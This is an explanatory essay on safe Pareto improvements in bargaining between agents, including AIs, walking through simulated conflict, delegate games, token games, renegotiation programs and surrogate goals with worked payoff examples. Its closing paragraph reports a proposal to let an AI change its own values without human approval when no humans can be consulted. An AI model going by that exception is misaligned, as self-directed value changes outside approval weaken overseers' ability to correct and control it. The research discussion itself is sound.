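When both sides make demands, they can agree on a substitute for fighting. Under *simulated conflict*, they bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They could also use a lottery. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties that could, instead of fighting over territory, award it by a lottery in which each side's chance of getting it equals its chance of winning the war.

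Suppose the territory is worth 100, one side would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 50. On average, war is then worth 10 to the stronger side and −10 to the weaker one. The lottery is worth 60 to the stronger side and 40 to the weaker one, so each gains 50 compared with war, and neither has to concede anything in the bargaining.

Surrogate goals and simulated conflict are both meant to be *safe Pareto improvements*. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

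*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the concept with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a delegate, who can demand the desert or let the other country have it. Both delegates will bring an army, because an armed country would invade an unarmed one. Aliceland's payoff comes first in the table.

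| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could agree to share the desert peacefully, for a payoff of 1 each. But if Aliceland expects Bobbesia to yield, it hopes for 2 and will reject that agreement. Bobbesia may be equally confident, so they may be unable to agree on any fixed outcome.

Instead, both countries can order their delegates to leave the armies at home, and pay them as if a clash of demands were still worth −3. The delegates face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But a clash between unarmed delegates is really worth 1 to each country. If each delegate would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If both would have demanded it every time, each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries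 don't need to know which case is true.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's formal definition, a new game is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to get at least as much from it as from the original. They show that the desert agreement qualifies under two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

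Each country's order has to depend on the other giving a matching order. If Aliceland secretly told its delegate that a clash was harmless, the delegate would always demand the desert. If Bobbesia's delegate foresaw this, it would yield, because it would still be trying to avoid −3, and Aliceland would get 2.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

It may be very hard to verify that a delegate cares about altered payoffs, especially if the delegate is a person or the country's own government. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that rely only on promises whose violation others could observe. Courts could enforce such promises, and anyone who broke one would risk their reputation.

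In one example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both send their navies, they go to war. Before choosing, they agree to play a *token game*. Each writes its choice on paper, and they reveal the papers together. They then carry out the lottery they had attached in advance to that pair of choices.

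| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% joint control, 40% each for one country controlling the whole seaway |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | First controls the whole seaway two times in three, second one time in three |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% joint control, 50% war |

The lotteries can improve on the original outcomes because control of the whole seaway is worth more in total than control of the disputed part. Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2, so each country has the same reasons as before to send its navy or make an announcement. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4.) The countries would still fight half the time after a clash. If they agreed never to fight, sending the navy would become more attractive, and they could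 no longer expect each other to choose as before.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), a later paper, considers agreements that involve outsiders. Suppose two drivers are playing chicken. A crash is worth −9 to each, and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. They write down their choices before driving, and promise that if both choose to drive straight on, they will both swerve, for 3 each, and pay 12 each to whoever holds a certain contract. Each still ends up with −9, so their incentives don't change. But they can sell the contract beforehand. If each chooses to drive straight on one time in six, the contract pays 24 one time in 36, so it is worth two-thirds of a unit on average. If they sell it for that much and split the money equally, each driver's average rises from 2.67 to 3.

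For this to work, the buyer must have no influence on the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the price until they have chosen. Otherwise, each driver could infer from the price what the buyer expected the other to do.

The same paper reports tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Safe Pareto improvements were substantially more common than under earlier methods when players could either pay each other or promise to destroy some of their own gains. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because players could use them to shift gains from one to the other.

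### Why a side might refuse

An agent that knows a clash will do little harm has less reason to moderate its demands. Take the two AIs that can each demand 40 or 60 out of 100, and get nothing if both demand 60. Suppose each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will demand 60. Both then demand 40 and get 50 each. Now suppose they agree that if both demand 60, each will get 40 instead of nothing. Demanding 60 is then at least as good as demanding 40 whatever the other does, and better if the other demands 40. So both demand 60 and get 40 each, which is 10 less than before.

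The agreement would have been a safe improvement if the demands had stayed the same. An AI might therefore take part only if it can be sure that the other side won't demand more as a result. The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two ways of making this condition precise:

- *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demand as it would if the other side declined to take part.
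- *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demand as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would decline.

An AI that demands 60 whether or not the other accepts the agreement satisfies participation independence. It violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 40 had it known there would be no agreement. The Center has not settled whether agents need to satisfy this stricter condition.

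Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a second version of the desert agreement, under which Aliceland gets the desert if both unarmed delegates demand it. Both versions prevent war, but Aliceland prefers the new one and Bobbesia the old one. If each insists on its favourite, they again risk war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever improvement the other proposes, since it would still avoid war, though it would probably get the smaller share of the gains.

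### When each side would choose to take part

DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each party has its own reasons to take part, even without agreeing on an improvement beforehand. In their example, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

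Suppose the owners submit programs that can read each other's code and *renegotiate*. Each program starts with a demand. If the demands clash, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. If any outcome is on both lists, the programs choose one. Otherwise, the original demands stand. A program can make its list depend on how the other program would choose its own, so it need not offer a fallback to a program that would have accepted something better for the first program's owner.

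Each owner can safely add the third slot to the list as a last resort. Offering it gives the other owner only 1, no more than they would get by giving in completely, so they have no reason to hold out for it. If both owners reason this way, each is certain to get at least 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each player gets at least the *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome, meaning any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. The proof relies on these main assumptions:

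1. The players know each other's payoffs, and their programs can read each other exactly.
2. They choose their programs independently.
3. Each is certain that a program which fails to reach a new agreement will treat a renegotiating program just as it would have treated that program's ordinary demand.
4. Each is certain that the other won't offer worse terms because it has added fallbacks of this limited kind.
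5. A player who expects the same payoff either way prefers to leave more room for agreement.
6. When the lists overlap, the rule for choosing an outcome is efficient, and adding outcomes that are at least as good for both players never leaves either worse off.

The guarantee is modest, since the third slot leaves both owners with 1, although either of the other slots would give one of them 3 at no loss to the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their assumptions can't guarantee anything better. But the guarantee would rule out the worst disasters. If each of two AIs would rather give in completely than see everything destroyed, neither would end up with less than it would have had by giving in.

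### What researchers have not settled

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda questions several of these assumptions. One AI may be able to announce its commitment first and influence the other's choice. The Center says its unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds in that case, but it still has to check this. The assumptions about punishment may also fail if agents rely on crude information about each other. An AI afraid of being exploited might ignore the details of another's program and demand more from any agent known to renegotiate.

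The agenda also reports a flaw that Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the published program. The program offers its fallback to any program that uses the same renegotiation method, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer depend on the other side's behaviour seems to fix this, but the Center has not yet confirmed this.

Verification may be an even greater obstacle. To trust the fallback, each side has to know what the other would have demanded without it, and neither can learn this by watching what the other does. The Center hopes surrogate goals might avoid the problem. An AI could adopt a surrogate goal and then leave all its bargaining to a successor with the same goal, so others would only have to verify the change of goal.

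It would then matter whether the AI adopts a surrogate goal before or after deciding how to respond to threats. If it adopts the goal first, it still cares about the surrogate threats it will face when it makes that decision. If it decides first, it knows that any threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, so it can be reckless. A threatener who realized this would have no reason to accept the surrogate.

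The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements if they can, but worries that their developers might accidentally prevent it. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against dangerous goals, but if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals that would apply only when the AI can't consult any humans.
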